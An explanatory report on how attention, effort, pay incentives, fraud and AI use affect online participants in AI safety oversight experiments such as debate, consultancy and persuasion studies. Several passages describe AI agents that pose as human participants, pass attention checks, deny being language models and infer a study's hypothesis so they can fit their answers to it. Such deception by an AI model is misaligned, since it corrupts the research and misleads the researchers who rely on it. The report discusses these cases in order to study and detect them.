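# Attention, effort and incentives of online participants in AI safety experiments

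## What AI safety experiments ask of paid online participants

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems reliable and under human control as the systems grow more capable. Much of this work relies on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people compare answers and the developer adjusts the system towards the ones they prefer. This goes wrong when people prefer a false answer because it is fluent or flattering, and the problem gets worse once the system knows more than the people checking it. *Scalable oversight* refers to procedures that might let a weaker judge, often a person, supervise a stronger system.

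Researchers test these procedures on people, many of whom come from crowdsourcing platforms, websites where members of the public take part in studies for money. A single experiment can need hundreds of judges, the participants who decide which answer or claim is correct. The judges must not already know the answers, because they stand in for a future overseer who faces a system that knows more than the overseer does. In practice, the judges work remotely for a few pounds or dollars and never meet the researchers.

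### Debate and consultancy

In a debate study, a judge reads an argument between two AI systems and picks an answer. The question might be why a lighthouse keeper left his island in a long story that the judge has not read. One system argues that he fell ill, the other that his employer dismissed him, and both may quote the story. The hope, which Irving and colleagues set out in 2018, is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an opponent is looking for the flaw.

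Real debate studies look much like this. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective stories with known culprits. One AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants read one six-turn debate and said who they thought was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side to exploit a weakness in human judgement, such as by padding its arguments or filling them with jargon. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right.

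To show that debate helps, researchers need to compare it with something, usually *consultancy*, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. A single adviser argues for one answer, which the researcher assigns so that the adviser is wrong half the time. In the lighthouse example, the judge would hear only the case for dismissal and could question the adviser before deciding whether to believe it. In a variant called *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. A judge who always agrees with the adviser would score 50% in ordinary consultancy, the same as guessing, but would match the adviser's accuracy in open consultancy.

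Consultancy resembles how people use AI now, though it may sound like an artificially weak baseline for debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both debate and consultancy with Prolific participants, using claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Judges chose between two statements before and after each debate or consultancy. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The contrast is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the debate judges happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, and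 more than half of their gain only brought them up to that level.

### Assisted oversight

Suppose an AI system reads a tenancy agreement and reports that the landlord must return the deposit within 30 days. Participants with no legal training have to say whether that is right. Half of them get only the agreement, and the other half also get an AI helper that points to relevant clauses and answers questions. The *assistance effect* is the accuracy of participants with the helper minus the accuracy of those without it. If 72% of those with the helper and 60% of those without it answer correctly, the effect is 12 percentage points.

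Some researchers test the same people twice instead. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 Prolific participants four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants answered each question alone, discussed it with a chatbot, then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%.

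The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot, when asked directly, correctly answered exactly three of the four given to each participant. A participant who always repeated those direct answers would have scored 75%, which was above the participants' average. A rise in accuracy after AI help is therefore weak evidence that participants evaluated the help.

### Persuasion and the use of a control group

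Persuasion studies ask participants for their opinions, so there are no right answers. A participant rates her agreement with a statement, such as "The town should charge cars to enter the centre", on a scale from 0 to 100. She chats for ten minutes with an AI system that argues for the charge, then rates the statement again. Safety researchers care about this partly because a system that can persuade voters could also persuade the people who audit it.

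Her rating might also change because she has had time to think or has guessed what the researchers hope to see. Researchers therefore use *random assignment*, in which a computer chooses at random who gets the persuasive chat (the *treatment* group) and who gets something harmless (the *control* group). In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and only the difference between the groups counted as persuasion. By that measure, untrained persuaders from Prolific moved people by 4.7 points on UK policy questions, and AI systems moved them by 8.2 points more. Both the untrained persuaders and the people they talked to were paid participants. The persuaders earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the most persuasive tenth.

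Random assignment spreads clever, careless and tired people evenly across groups. Without it, a difference between groups may only reflect who was in them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a Prolific study of claims about COVID-19, put 68 judges through consultancy sessions and then selected 51 of them for the debate phase, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. Selecting diligent judges is a sensible way to get good data, but in a plain comparison of the 68 with the 51, any effect of the extra diligence would look like an effect of debate. Random assignment also balances the groups only at the start, and some people who would have finished a short chat may still give up on a long transcript.

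### How the platforms recruit and pay

Researchers used to be able to recruit participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people did small jobs for a few cents each, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* explains that tasks were open to every active worker unless the researcher set extra requirements. Amazon stopped accepting work on MTurk on 30 September 2026, after 21 years. Results from MTurk remain in the literature, but new studies have to use other platforms.

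Prolific, which supplied participants for all the experiments above, controls entry more tightly. According to its *Methodological Justification Pack*, it invites 13% of the people on its waiting list and accepts 55% of those it invites, so about 7 in 100 applicants get in. Applicants show a government document and record a live video selfie. Researchers see only an ID code and some background data. They can screen further by language or by *approval rate*, the share of a participant's past submissions that researchers accepted. Carro and colleagues required an approval rate of 95%, Recchia and colleagues 97%, and Liu and colleagues 100%.

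A high approval rate is a weaker guarantee of accurate work than it seems. A researcher can approve a finished submission, which triggers payment, or reject it, which denies the participant payment and damages her record. Too many rejections end her membership. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* allows rejection only on narrow grounds, including failed attention checks (items with an obvious right answer), extreme speed, and plain low effort such as gibberish in a text box. Researchers may drop a participant from the analysis for getting the task's answers wrong, but they cannot reject her submission for it and still have to pay her.

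The speed rule is also looser than it sounds. It covers people who finish more than three standard deviations faster than the mean. If a study takes 15 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes or more, the cut-off is zero minutes or less, so nobody can break the rule.

Prolific puts its overall rejection rate for 2025 at 0.5% and takes this as a sign that it screens people effectively before they reach a study. That may be right, but rules that forbid most rejections would also keep the rate low. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the researchers excluded 31 of 400 participants, nearly 8%, for failing a check on the story or moving through the debate at more than 400 words a minute, even though every participant had a spotless record.

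Participants receive *base pay* for finishing, whatever the quality of their answers, and can also earn a *correctness bonus* that depends on how many answers are right. Prolific requires base pay of at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. It tells researchers not to count bonuses towards the minimum. Liu and colleagues paid a base of $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, or $18 an hour, plus 50 cents for naming the real culprit. Some bonuses reward something other than correct answers. Recchia and colleagues offered £6 to participants whose way of questioning the chatbot made another AI more accurate when that AI imitated it.

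Researchers have no settled practice for paying participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI help. Base pay was mentioned in 83 of them, and 47 reported both base pay and a bonus. Most often, the researchers gave no reason for the amount they chose.

### The same task from the participant's side

Researchers tend to think in hourly rates, but participants usually see a fixed sum for a finished task. A participant's hourly wage is that sum divided by the time she takes, which is partly up to her. Prolific's *Underpaying studies* gives the example of a £2 study that should take 20 minutes and so pays £6 an hour. If it takes 40 minutes, the wage is £3 an hour. By the same arithmetic, someone who finishes in 10 minutes earns £12 an hour.

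Take the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid, and leave the bonus aside:

| Minutes spent | Hourly wage |
|---|---|
| 15 | $18.00 |
| 14 | $19.29 |
| 10 | $27.00 |
| 8 | $33.75 |
| 7 | $38.57 |

Finishing in 14 minutes instead of 15 raises a participant's hourly wage by $1.29, while finishing in 7 minutes instead of 8 raises it by $4.82. Each further minute saved raises the wage by more than the one before, so the incentive to hurry grows as the participant speeds up.

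Prolific asks researchers to top up payments when a study turns out to pay too little. It judges this by the median completion time, so if most participants rush, the study appears to pay well and those who take longer to read carefully get nothing extra.

This doesn't mean that participants cheat. Rushing benefits them only if another study is waiting or they would rather be doing something else. Many people find a detective puzzle more fun than a questionnaire, and a rejection can lose them future work. Most MTurk workers guarded their approval ratings zealously, according to Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work*. Researchers also deliberately slow participants down. Liu and colleagues kept each turn of the debate on the screen for a minimum time before participants could continue. This removes much of the reward for rushing, though it doesn't ensure that participants read the text. Flat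 pay still doesn't reward careful thought, because participants are promised the same pay even if their answers are wrong.

### Four reasons for a wrong answer

In the lighthouse example, the keeper's employer dismissed him, but a judge answered that he fell ill. She may have read everything, thought hard and found the false case more convincing. If so, she lacked the *ability* to answer this question correctly with this much help, and debate studies are designed to measure that ability.

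Alternatively, the participant may never have taken in the arguments. *Inattentive responding* means answering without reading or processing the material, whatever the reason, such as a crying child, a television or having already done dozens of studies that day.

She may also have read every line but chosen not to weigh the quotations against each other. *Effort* is the time and thought that a participant chooses to spend, not the most she could manage. Attention and effort overlap, since people often skip the reading by choice. The distinction matters because an attention check can catch a judge who did not read, but a judge who read and then guessed will usually pass it. Better pay might change how hard a judge tries, but she still won't learn contract law in a few hours.

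The last possibility is that a language model produced the answer. A program built on one may have completed the whole session, or a real participant may have pasted the question into a chatbot and copied the reply.

These cases look the same in the data because each is recorded as a wrong answer. Some guesses are also recorded as right. If ten judges guess between two options, about five will be right, and their answers will look the same as those of five judges who understood the debate. Carro and colleagues found that human judges were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much of the other 42.4% came from the limits of human judgement and how much came from judges who were only trying to finish the task.

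How low effort affects a result depends on what participants answer when they aren't trying. In a debate, they pick a side more or less at random, which makes human judges look weaker than they are. With an AI helper that is right three times in four, the easiest response is to repeat its answer, so researchers may credit the assistance for a judgement the participant never made. In a persuasion study, participants may skim the chat and leave their rating unchanged. The central question is when low effort makes human judges look weaker or AI assistance look stronger than they are, and when it has the opposite effect or none.

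## Inattentive responding and how it is detected

Suppose a judge in the lighthouse study answers that the keeper fell ill, and the researcher wants to know whether she read the debate. He didn't see her, so he has only a record of what she clicked and typed, and how long she took. Any detector that relies on this kind of record will sometimes flag a participant who was reading (a *false alarm*) and sometimes let through one who wasn't (a *miss*). Making a detector stricter to reduce misses usually produces more false alarms.

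### Inattention and its lookalikes

Inattentive responding often overlaps with *satisficing*, a term from survey research for doing just enough to get by. A judge who stops reading a debate because the first speech seems plausible is satisficing, though she paid attention to part of the debate. A judge who skips the whole transcript to save time is both satisficing and inattentive.

A judge who misunderstands the task may read every word and still believe that her job is to pick the better-written argument. Clearer instructions would help her, but a warning to pay attention would not. *Trolling* means giving absurd or provocative answers on purpose, which a person can do even after reading carefully.

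Sometimes the person using an account is not who the researcher thinks. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) describes Facebook groups where people buy established MTurk accounts, with approval rates of 95% and 5,000 completed tasks. A buyer who knows little English may try hard and still understand almost nothing of a question on contract law. In *The micro-task market for lemons* (2021), Ahler, Roush and Sood asked MTurk participants who were supposedly in the United States to type the date. In July 2020, about 17% put the day before the month, which few Americans do. These participants took slightly longer than the others on average, so some may have been trying to read.

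### Attention checks

Some attention checks are plain instructions in the middle of a questionnaire, such as "Choose strongly disagree for this item". Others ask participants to leave a text box empty or to say whether they have a kind of colour blindness that doesn't exist.

A single attention check misses some random clickers and flags some attentive participants, but using several checks can reduce both errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants click at random, and the attentive ones fail 3% of checks. One check with five options flags 80 of the random clickers, because the other 20 pick the right option by luck. It also flags 27 of the 900 attentive participants, so a quarter of the people it flags were paying attention. A researcher who uses four such checks and flags only participants who fail at least two would flag about 97 random clickers and about 5 attentive participants.

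Cuskley and Sulik (2024) note that 14% to 18% of motivated or supervised participants fail attention checks even in a laboratory. This is a good reason not to drop someone for a single failure, and Cuskley and Sulik follow that rule in their own work. A judge in a debate experiment can lose concentration for a few seconds and miss the check, but still have read the debate. Some people also fail because they overthink the question. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, mention an earlier study in which a participant considered the item "All my friends are aliens" and reasoned that we are all aliens if there is life elsewhere.

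Adding more checks doesn't help with participants who have learned to spot them. Someone who takes hundreds of surveys a year can skim for the sentence that looks out of place, answer it correctly and ignore the rest. Ahler and colleagues suspect that this inflated MTurk's scores in earlier studies of attentiveness, since experienced workers knew to answer those questions carefully. Douglas and colleagues cite a study of MTurk workers in which 15% of participants filled in a personality questionnaire incoherently. Roughly one in seven of them, or about 2% of the whole sample, still passed the checks.

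### Questions about the material

A comprehension question asks about the material itself, such as who employed the lighthouse keeper. It tests more directly whether participants took in the material than an instruction to tick "strongly agree", which they can notice without taking in anything else.

Douglas and colleagues gave the same survey to about 500 to 650 people from each of five sources: MTurk, Prolific, the survey company Qualtrics, students at their own university, and CloudResearch, which filters MTurk's workers for researchers. Halfway through, participants watched one of three 75-second videos about sustainability. Later they read descriptions of all three and had to pick the one they had seen.

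| Share of participants who | MTurk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chose "strongly agree" when told to | 94% | 97% | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| recalled a colour named in the consent form | 76% | 96% | 99% | 94% | 93% |
| picked the right description of the video | 52% | 82% | 83% | 75% | 73% |
| took more than three minutes | 83% | 89% | 90% | 79% | 82% |
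| met the combined standard for high quality | 26% | 62% | 68% | 53% | 53% |

On Prolific, at least 98% of participants passed each of the five attention checks, but 17% picked the wrong video. A guesser would be right a third of the time, so if every error came from guessing, about another 8% guessed correctly and about a quarter of participants had not taken in the video. On MTurk the same calculation gives about 72%. The true figures could be lower, because some people may have watched the video and forgotten it or found the descriptions confusing. Even so, a researcher who saw only the attention checks would have thought that nearly everyone on Prolific was following.

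The video in that survey had roughly the same role as a debate transcript in a safety experiment, in that it was supposed to change people's answers. It was also much shorter and easier than a transcript. Passing a check unrelated to the transcript is therefore weak evidence that a judge read it.

A hard comprehension question can also flag attentive participants who found the material difficult. In an oversight study, where the material is meant to be difficult, such a question would flag less able judges along with careless ones. An easy question avoids this but lets more guessers through, and if it has only two options, about half of them will pass.

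The high-quality standard in the last row of the table measures more than attention. To meet it, participants had to fail no more than one attention check, take at least three minutes, write nothing meaningless in the comment box, and say that their own data were good. They also could not share an account, internet address or location with another participant. Nearly half of the MTurk sample failed on location alone. A shared location may point to fraud, but it isn't evidence that anyone failed to read. Other researchers have nevertheless cited the 74% of MTurk participants who missed the standard as an estimate of how many were careless.

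### Response times

Speed can reveal inattention because nobody can absorb a page in two seconds. Douglas and colleagues set their minimum completion time at three minutes because the survey had 106 items and a 75-second video, which comes to 181 seconds at one second per item. They admit that this is lenient, since many of the items take longer than a second to read.

A time limit can catch only people who hurry, so it misses a judge who leaves the debate open while watching television. The median time in that study was 619 seconds on MTurk, which had the worst data, and 625 seconds on Prolific, which had the best. In a 2018 survey by Ahler and colleagues, participants who gave implausible answers or had suspicious internet addresses took almost three minutes longer than the rest.

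Cuskley and Sulik point out that a participant who took two hours to finish may have opened the survey, gone away, and then answered attentively. They recommend recording the time between clicks and whether the participant has switched to another window. MTurk workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) considered minimum response times biased and largely ineffective.

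Excluding participants for finishing too quickly also produces false alarms, because experienced participants work fast. In the July 2020 survey by Ahler and colleagues, participants who reported more than 1,000 completed tasks finished in 281 seconds on average, compared with 452 seconds for those who reported 500 to 1,000. The researchers flagged 11% of the faster group as low quality and 34% of the slower group, so dropping the fastest participants would have removed some of the best.

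Experience helps a judge get through the familiar parts of a survey quickly, such as the consent form and the rating scales, but it helps much less with an argument she has never seen. The limit of 400 words a minute that Liu and colleagues applied to their debates is easier to defend than a limit on the whole session, because it covers only the new text.

### Opposite statements

Researchers can look for inattentive responding by checking whether participants contradict themselves, for example by agreeing both that they talk a lot and that they rarely talk. This doesn't require adding questions that look like attention checks.

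In *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) gave 27 such pairs to four samples in 2024. He recruited 100 people from Connect, CloudResearch's own platform, in April and 100 from Prolific in July. His two MTurk samples were 400 people recruited in April without any filter, and 600 recruited in November who had completed over 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%. Everyone was in the United States and received $1.15, or about $8 an hour.

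People who read the statements and agree more with one should agree less with its opposite, so the two answers should be negatively correlated. On Connect and Prolific, the correlations were negative for all 27 pairs of opposite statements, although a few were too weak to rule out chance. In both MTurk samples, 26 of the 27 were clearly positive. For example, people who said they never got sick also tended to say they were almost always suffering from a cold.

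The likely cause is that people gave similar answers all the way down the page. If one person ticks "agree" for everything and another ticks "disagree" for everything, any two statements will appear positively correlated. Random clicking can't explain this, since it would pull the correlations towards zero without making them positive, so careless answers can reverse a finding as well as weaken it.

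Kay then applied three common screens, removing anyone who averaged under two seconds per item, gave the same answer to more than half the items in a row, or failed at least two of four attention checks. The screens removed 47% of the unfiltered MTurk sample, and 18 of the 27 pairs still correlated positively. They removed 61% of the sample with good records, and 7 pairs remained positive. The only pair that became clearly negative was the statements about being a Democrat and being a Republican. Many of the remaining participants still contradicted themselves. Some may have alternated between "agree" and "strongly agree", which a screen for identical answers would not catch.

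Researchers can also use the pairs to judge individuals, by checking whether a person's answers to opposite statements rise and fall together. This pattern appeared in 48% of the unfiltered MTurk participants and 43% of those with good records, compared with 1% on Connect and none on Prolific. Someone who clicks at random would show it only about half the time, so the MTurk figures probably leave out many careless people.

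False alarms arise when the statements aren't opposites. Answers to "I have many pets" and "I have few pets" were barely related even on Prolific, perhaps because someone with two dogs might disagree with both. Kay also tried two nonsense items, "I am ffhjhl" and "I am sqnmmp", and expected answers to them to be unrelated. Attentive people gave both the same answer, which is reasonable because neither means anything.

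Kay concludes that the average MTurk dataset cannot be trusted. His evidence supports this for questionnaires like his, though all of it comes from a few days in 2024. The good result for Prolific shows only that 100 people on one day in July read single-sentence statements for about nine minutes. Reading a long debate and weighing the quotations is much more demanding.

### Open-ended answers

Typed answers used to be among the harder things to fake. *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* describes a survey that asked, "Does the moon ever need a haircut?" Pasting the question into a search engine brings up advice on timing haircuts by horoscope. Participants also had to name objects in pictures chosen so that an image search would give the wrong answer.

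People who are paying attention can still give strange answers. Cuskley and Sulik draw on *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* (Fowler, Jiao and Pitts, 2022), which analysed almost 1,400 comments from workers. Many workers complained about open or repetitive questions because they couldn't see what the researcher wanted, and some people answer oddly because they find a question pointless. Poor English also produces odd answers. When Kay asked participants whether they were a large language model, 27% of the unfiltered MTurk sample replied "English", apparently because they thought he was asking what language they spoke.

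*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* warns that participants can hide their inattention by submitting text from a chatbot, so a fluent answer is now weaker evidence that a participant paid attention.

### What suspicious participants do to an experiment

Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires, but Ahler and colleagues measured how suspicious participants affected the result of an experiment. In June 2020 they told about 1,500 MTurk workers that US unemployment had fallen from 5.0% to 4.8% during 2016, and inflation from 2.1% to 1.9%. Half read that this happened while Barack Obama was president, and half that it happened while Republicans controlled Congress. Participants then said whether each figure had got better, stayed the same or got worse. The researchers expected participants to rate the figures more generously when their own party got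 the credit.

The researchers flagged participants who had suspicious internet addresses, such as one that several people had used, or who claimed two or more unusual traits, such as having an artificial limb and belonging to a gang. Among unflagged participants, crediting their own party raised ratings of the change in unemployment by 12.5 points and ratings of the change in inflation by 9.1 points. In the whole sample, the effects were about 10 and 6 points, or 80% and about 66% as large. Averaging these percentages, with more weight on the more precise estimate, the researchers estimated that including flagged participants reduced the effect by 28%. In an experiment from their 2018 survey, the reduction was 10%.

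This shrinking, called *attenuation*, happens because people who didn't take in the wording answer the same way whichever version they saw. However, the 28% doesn't measure inattention alone. The study looked for deception and explicitly left inattentiveness out of its scope. Some flagged participants may have been in another country and read the question closely, but had no feelings about either American party, so the wording would not have moved them.

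Their label for people who claimed several rare traits, "trolls", is also uncertain. The share of participants who did so rose from 6% in 2018 to 21% in July 2020, under the same entry requirements. Some were probably joking, but others may have ticked "yes" to everything, either without reading or in the hope of qualifying for more studies.

Very fast participants responded to the party wording about as strongly as everyone else, but they made up only about 6% of the sample, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. Workers with more than 1,000 completed tasks reacted most strongly, by 15 points on unemployment. They may have read more closely, or they may have taken enough surveys to guess what the researchers wanted. Neither a speed limit nor an attention check can distinguish a careful reader from a participant who has worked out the hypothesis.

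### Fraudulent people and bots

*The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (Jaffe, Moss and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the bad data researchers began to notice on MTurk in 2018 came from people outside the United States who had lied about where they were. Many researchers had blamed bots, meaning simple programs that fill in forms. The paper's evidence comes from four studies over five years, on platforms including MTurk and Lucid.

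*The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of MTurk workers with a record of bad data. The researchers showed them pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an aubergine, which Americans call "eggplant" and Indians call "brinjal". Among these workers, 96% gave the Indian names. They also said "yes" more often than "no", and they guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, as people usually do. The researchers then invited respondents who looked like bots to video interviews and met real people, many of whom spoke little English.

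The picture test is better evidence than the interviews, because a program would never have taken part in an interview. One of the researchers, Leib Litman, also cofounded CloudResearch, which sells protection against bad respondents. But Ahler and colleagues, who had no such commercial interest, reached a similar view of bots in 2018 and 2020, when every participant they tested passed a standard bot-detection test.

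The studies by Jaffe and colleagues ended in 2023, and an AI agent built by the political scientist Sean Westwood has since passed most of the usual checks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that newer comparisons of the platforms look mainly for such agents, and that MTurk performs worst in those too.

In judging tasks, a fraudulent participant who can't follow the debate and a bot that clicks at random both add guesses to the data. The distinction between them matters more for prevention, since a test for software won't stop a person using a bought account, and a reminder to concentrate won't help someone who can't read the language.

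### Whether researchers or platforms are to blame

Webb and Tangney (2022), in *Too Good to Be True*, reported that only 14 of 529 MTurk participants (2.6%) gave valid data. Cuskley and Sulik reply that 329 of the 529 never took the survey, because they were ineligible or failed a quiz on the consent form. Attention checks removed 16 of the 156 people who reached them, about 10%, which is lower than the laboratory rates. The survey could take 50 minutes and asked participants to write 20 sentences, for a payment that Cuskley and Sulik estimate at $6. They think some of the odd answers may have come from bored participants.

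They argue more broadly that researchers are responsible for the quality of their data because they choose the length of the task, the pay and the recruitment filters. *Are We The Baddies?* (2025), a political science preprint, similarly suggests that researchers who pay too little may be to blame for the poor data they get. Ahler and colleagues, for example, paid participants 75 cents for 15 minutes in June 2020, or $3 an hour.

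But dull tasks and low pay can't explain the gap between platforms. Kay used the same questionnaire and fee on every platform, and got consistent answers on Prolific and contradictory ones on MTurk. Douglas and colleagues also paid the same amount, $0.96, on MTurk, CloudResearch and Prolific. Years of low pay may have driven careful workers away from MTurk, but neither study could test that.

Weak screening by the platform is a more direct explanation. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* notes that MTurk relied mainly on approval rates, which careless accounts could keep high. In the study by Douglas and colleagues, 26% of participants recruited directly on MTurk met the standard for high quality, compared with 62% of those recruited through CloudResearch, which filtered the same pool of workers first. This also fits part of Cuskley and Sulik's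 argument, because any researcher could have paid for the filter. Each high-quality participant cost $4.36 on MTurk directly, $2.00 through CloudResearch and $1.90 on Prolific, the cheapest option.

Now that MTurk has closed and most safety experiments recruit from platforms that screen people, task design deserves more attention. Cuskley and Sulik recommend that online surveys take 5 to 15 minutes, and at most about 20, because people speed up and grow careless towards the end of longer ones. In a debate study, the judge gives her most important answer, the verdict, after reading the whole transcript, when she is most likely to be hurrying.

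## Automated and AI-assisted responses

A participant who is judging a long debate and wants to finish quickly can paste the transcript into a chatbot, ask which side is right and submit its answer instead of guessing. The chatbot may be right more often than the participant would have been, so AI use can make participants look more able than they are, while guessing makes them look less able.

### Bots, agents and borrowed answers

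*Scripted bots* are the simple form-filling programs that many researchers blamed for bad data on MTurk. They can only add guesses to a debate study. An *autonomous AI respondent*, or AI agent, is a program built on a language model that completes the whole study without a human. It can process the arguments about the lighthouse keeper and may well reach the right verdict.

An *AI-assisted response* is one that a real participant got partly or wholly from an AI tool the study did not provide. She might paste a chatbot's paragraph into the box that asks for her reasons. Or she might ask a chatbot on her phone whether the keeper fell ill, click the option it favours and explain the choice in her own words. A record of her keystrokes shows the pasting but not the conversation on her phone.

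Automated and AI-assisted responses overlap in practice. NORC's literature review *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) describes fraudsters who answer the first questions by hand to pass the screening, then let a bot finish. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) treats partial use of AI and full delegation to it as two ends of a continuum. It also describes *spillover*, where participants behave differently because they suspect, rightly or wrongly, that AI is involved. For example, someone who thinks everyone else is cheating with a chatbot may stop trying.

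*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* uses the same division. It rates the risk as highest for text-heavy tasks and lower in settings that verify participants' identities. A debate study on Prolific has both features, so its risk is hard to judge from this division alone.

Some AI use does no harm. If a researcher analyses only verdicts, a judge can have a chatbot fix the spelling in her reasons, but it is a serious problem if the chatbot chose the verdict.

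### What an AI agent can do

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI agent on 20 attention checks, 300 times each. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%, so such checks do little to stop a program that processes every word.

Some researchers try to detect AI with tasks that are easy for a language model but nearly impossible for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. One AI agent declined 97.7% of these tasks. Given instructions to type 17 if human or the first five digits of pi if a language model, it typed 17 every time. It also did well on questions about short passages, so it would probably pass a comprehension question about a debate too.

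Another of Westwood's results may be more troubling for experiments, because it shows that the agent can infer what a study is testing. When he gave it materials from a well-known study of whether Americans are less willing to attack democracies than other countries, it identified the purpose in 85% of runs with one version of the materials and 96% with the other. Once an agent has inferred the hypothesis, it can give answers that fit it. In an oversight study, such answers could make assistance appear to have an effect when it has none.

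In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey from a link is much easier for an AI than going undetected on a platform such as Prolific, which checks identity and tracks each account's behaviour across studies. They also object that nobody else can check Westwood's claims because he withheld his code. That objection holds, though withholding the code is understandable for a tool that could distort opinion polls.

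*PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, received the reply in February 2026 and rejected it in May. Andrew Gordon, one of the reply's authors, works for Prolific, and another, David Rothschild, used to advise the company. Prolific has an obvious interest in reassuring researchers about AI agents, but the reply's distinction between passing a survey and surviving on a platform is still sound.

Ordinary commercial agents may also behave differently from an agent that a researcher has told to pass as human. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tried Claude, Gemini and Perplexity agents on their own survey. The agents' behaviour varied, but they often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer questions meant for people.

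### How often agents take part

Westwood wrote that the scale of AI fraud was unknown. To estimate it, Gordon, Rothschild and others recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk as automated, and 1% or fewer on every other platform.

According to Retraction Watch, the flagged responses were mostly inconsistent and showed little comprehension, whereas AI agents that the researchers ran through the same survey beat humans on nearly every measure. The flagged respondents were therefore probably scripted bots. If so, the study found almost no AI agents on any platform, including MTurk.

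The conclusion depends on the detector, which Prolific built. In a test, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. But the test used only five agents, one of them Prolific's own, and someone trying to avoid detection might build a different kind. Prolific also paid for the study and employs two of its authors. Westwood, who turned down an invitation to take part, objects that outsiders can't test the detector. Gordon and Rothschild worked on both this study and the reply to Westwood, so the study and the reply shouldn't count as independent evidence.

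*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* developed its own tests and gave them to participants on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% failed, compared with only 2.4% of people tested in person. AI agents may account for some of the gap, but the people tested in person were also supervised. Human participants at home might fail the same test because they are tired or using a chatbot.

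Both studies suggest that the risk depends heavily on the platform and that at least some platforms have few agents. Neither can rule out agents good enough to pass the tests.

### How often participants use a chatbot

There is better evidence that real participants use AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke data from three Prolific studies, run between May and July 2025 with a total of 928 participants. The researchers flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer, then checked each case by hand. About 9% had submitted something they could not have typed themselves, despite steps to deter cheating.

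The method can't show where the text came from. Some of it may have come from a website or another person, and the flagged participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with someone else in the study. The method would have missed a participant who read a chatbot's answer and retyped it, so the true share could also be above 9%.

The flagged participants outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer from the 50th to about the 93rd percentile, but their answers to questionnaire scales were less consistent. Xu and Malkin saw a similar pattern in their survey about drones, where 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91% of the rest. Most of those suspected users were on MTurk, where many participants were careless anyway, which may explain some of the difference. Still, people may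 use AI for the hard or tedious parts and click through the rest without much thought.

In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants on Prolific (4 out of 50) and 84% on MTurk of using AI. In a survey of around 800 Prolific participants described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a third said they at least sometimes used AI for open-ended questions. Their most common reason was needing help expressing their thoughts.

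By far the largest study found a much lower figure. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly. They matched the times of the chats to 712,930 submissions on Prolific and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of submissions, although 68% of participants had used it for at least one. The heaviest users, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

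The 1% could be too low. Three-quarters of these people also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers didn't have, and people who cheat a lot may be reluctant to hand over their chats. The estimate could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the group was a regular ChatGPT user.

Much of the difference between these figures comes from what they count. A third of participants could use AI occasionally even if only 1% of submissions contain AI output. The 1% figure is an average across all kinds of studies, including many that give people little reason to use a chatbot, whereas the 9% figure comes from three studies with typed answers.

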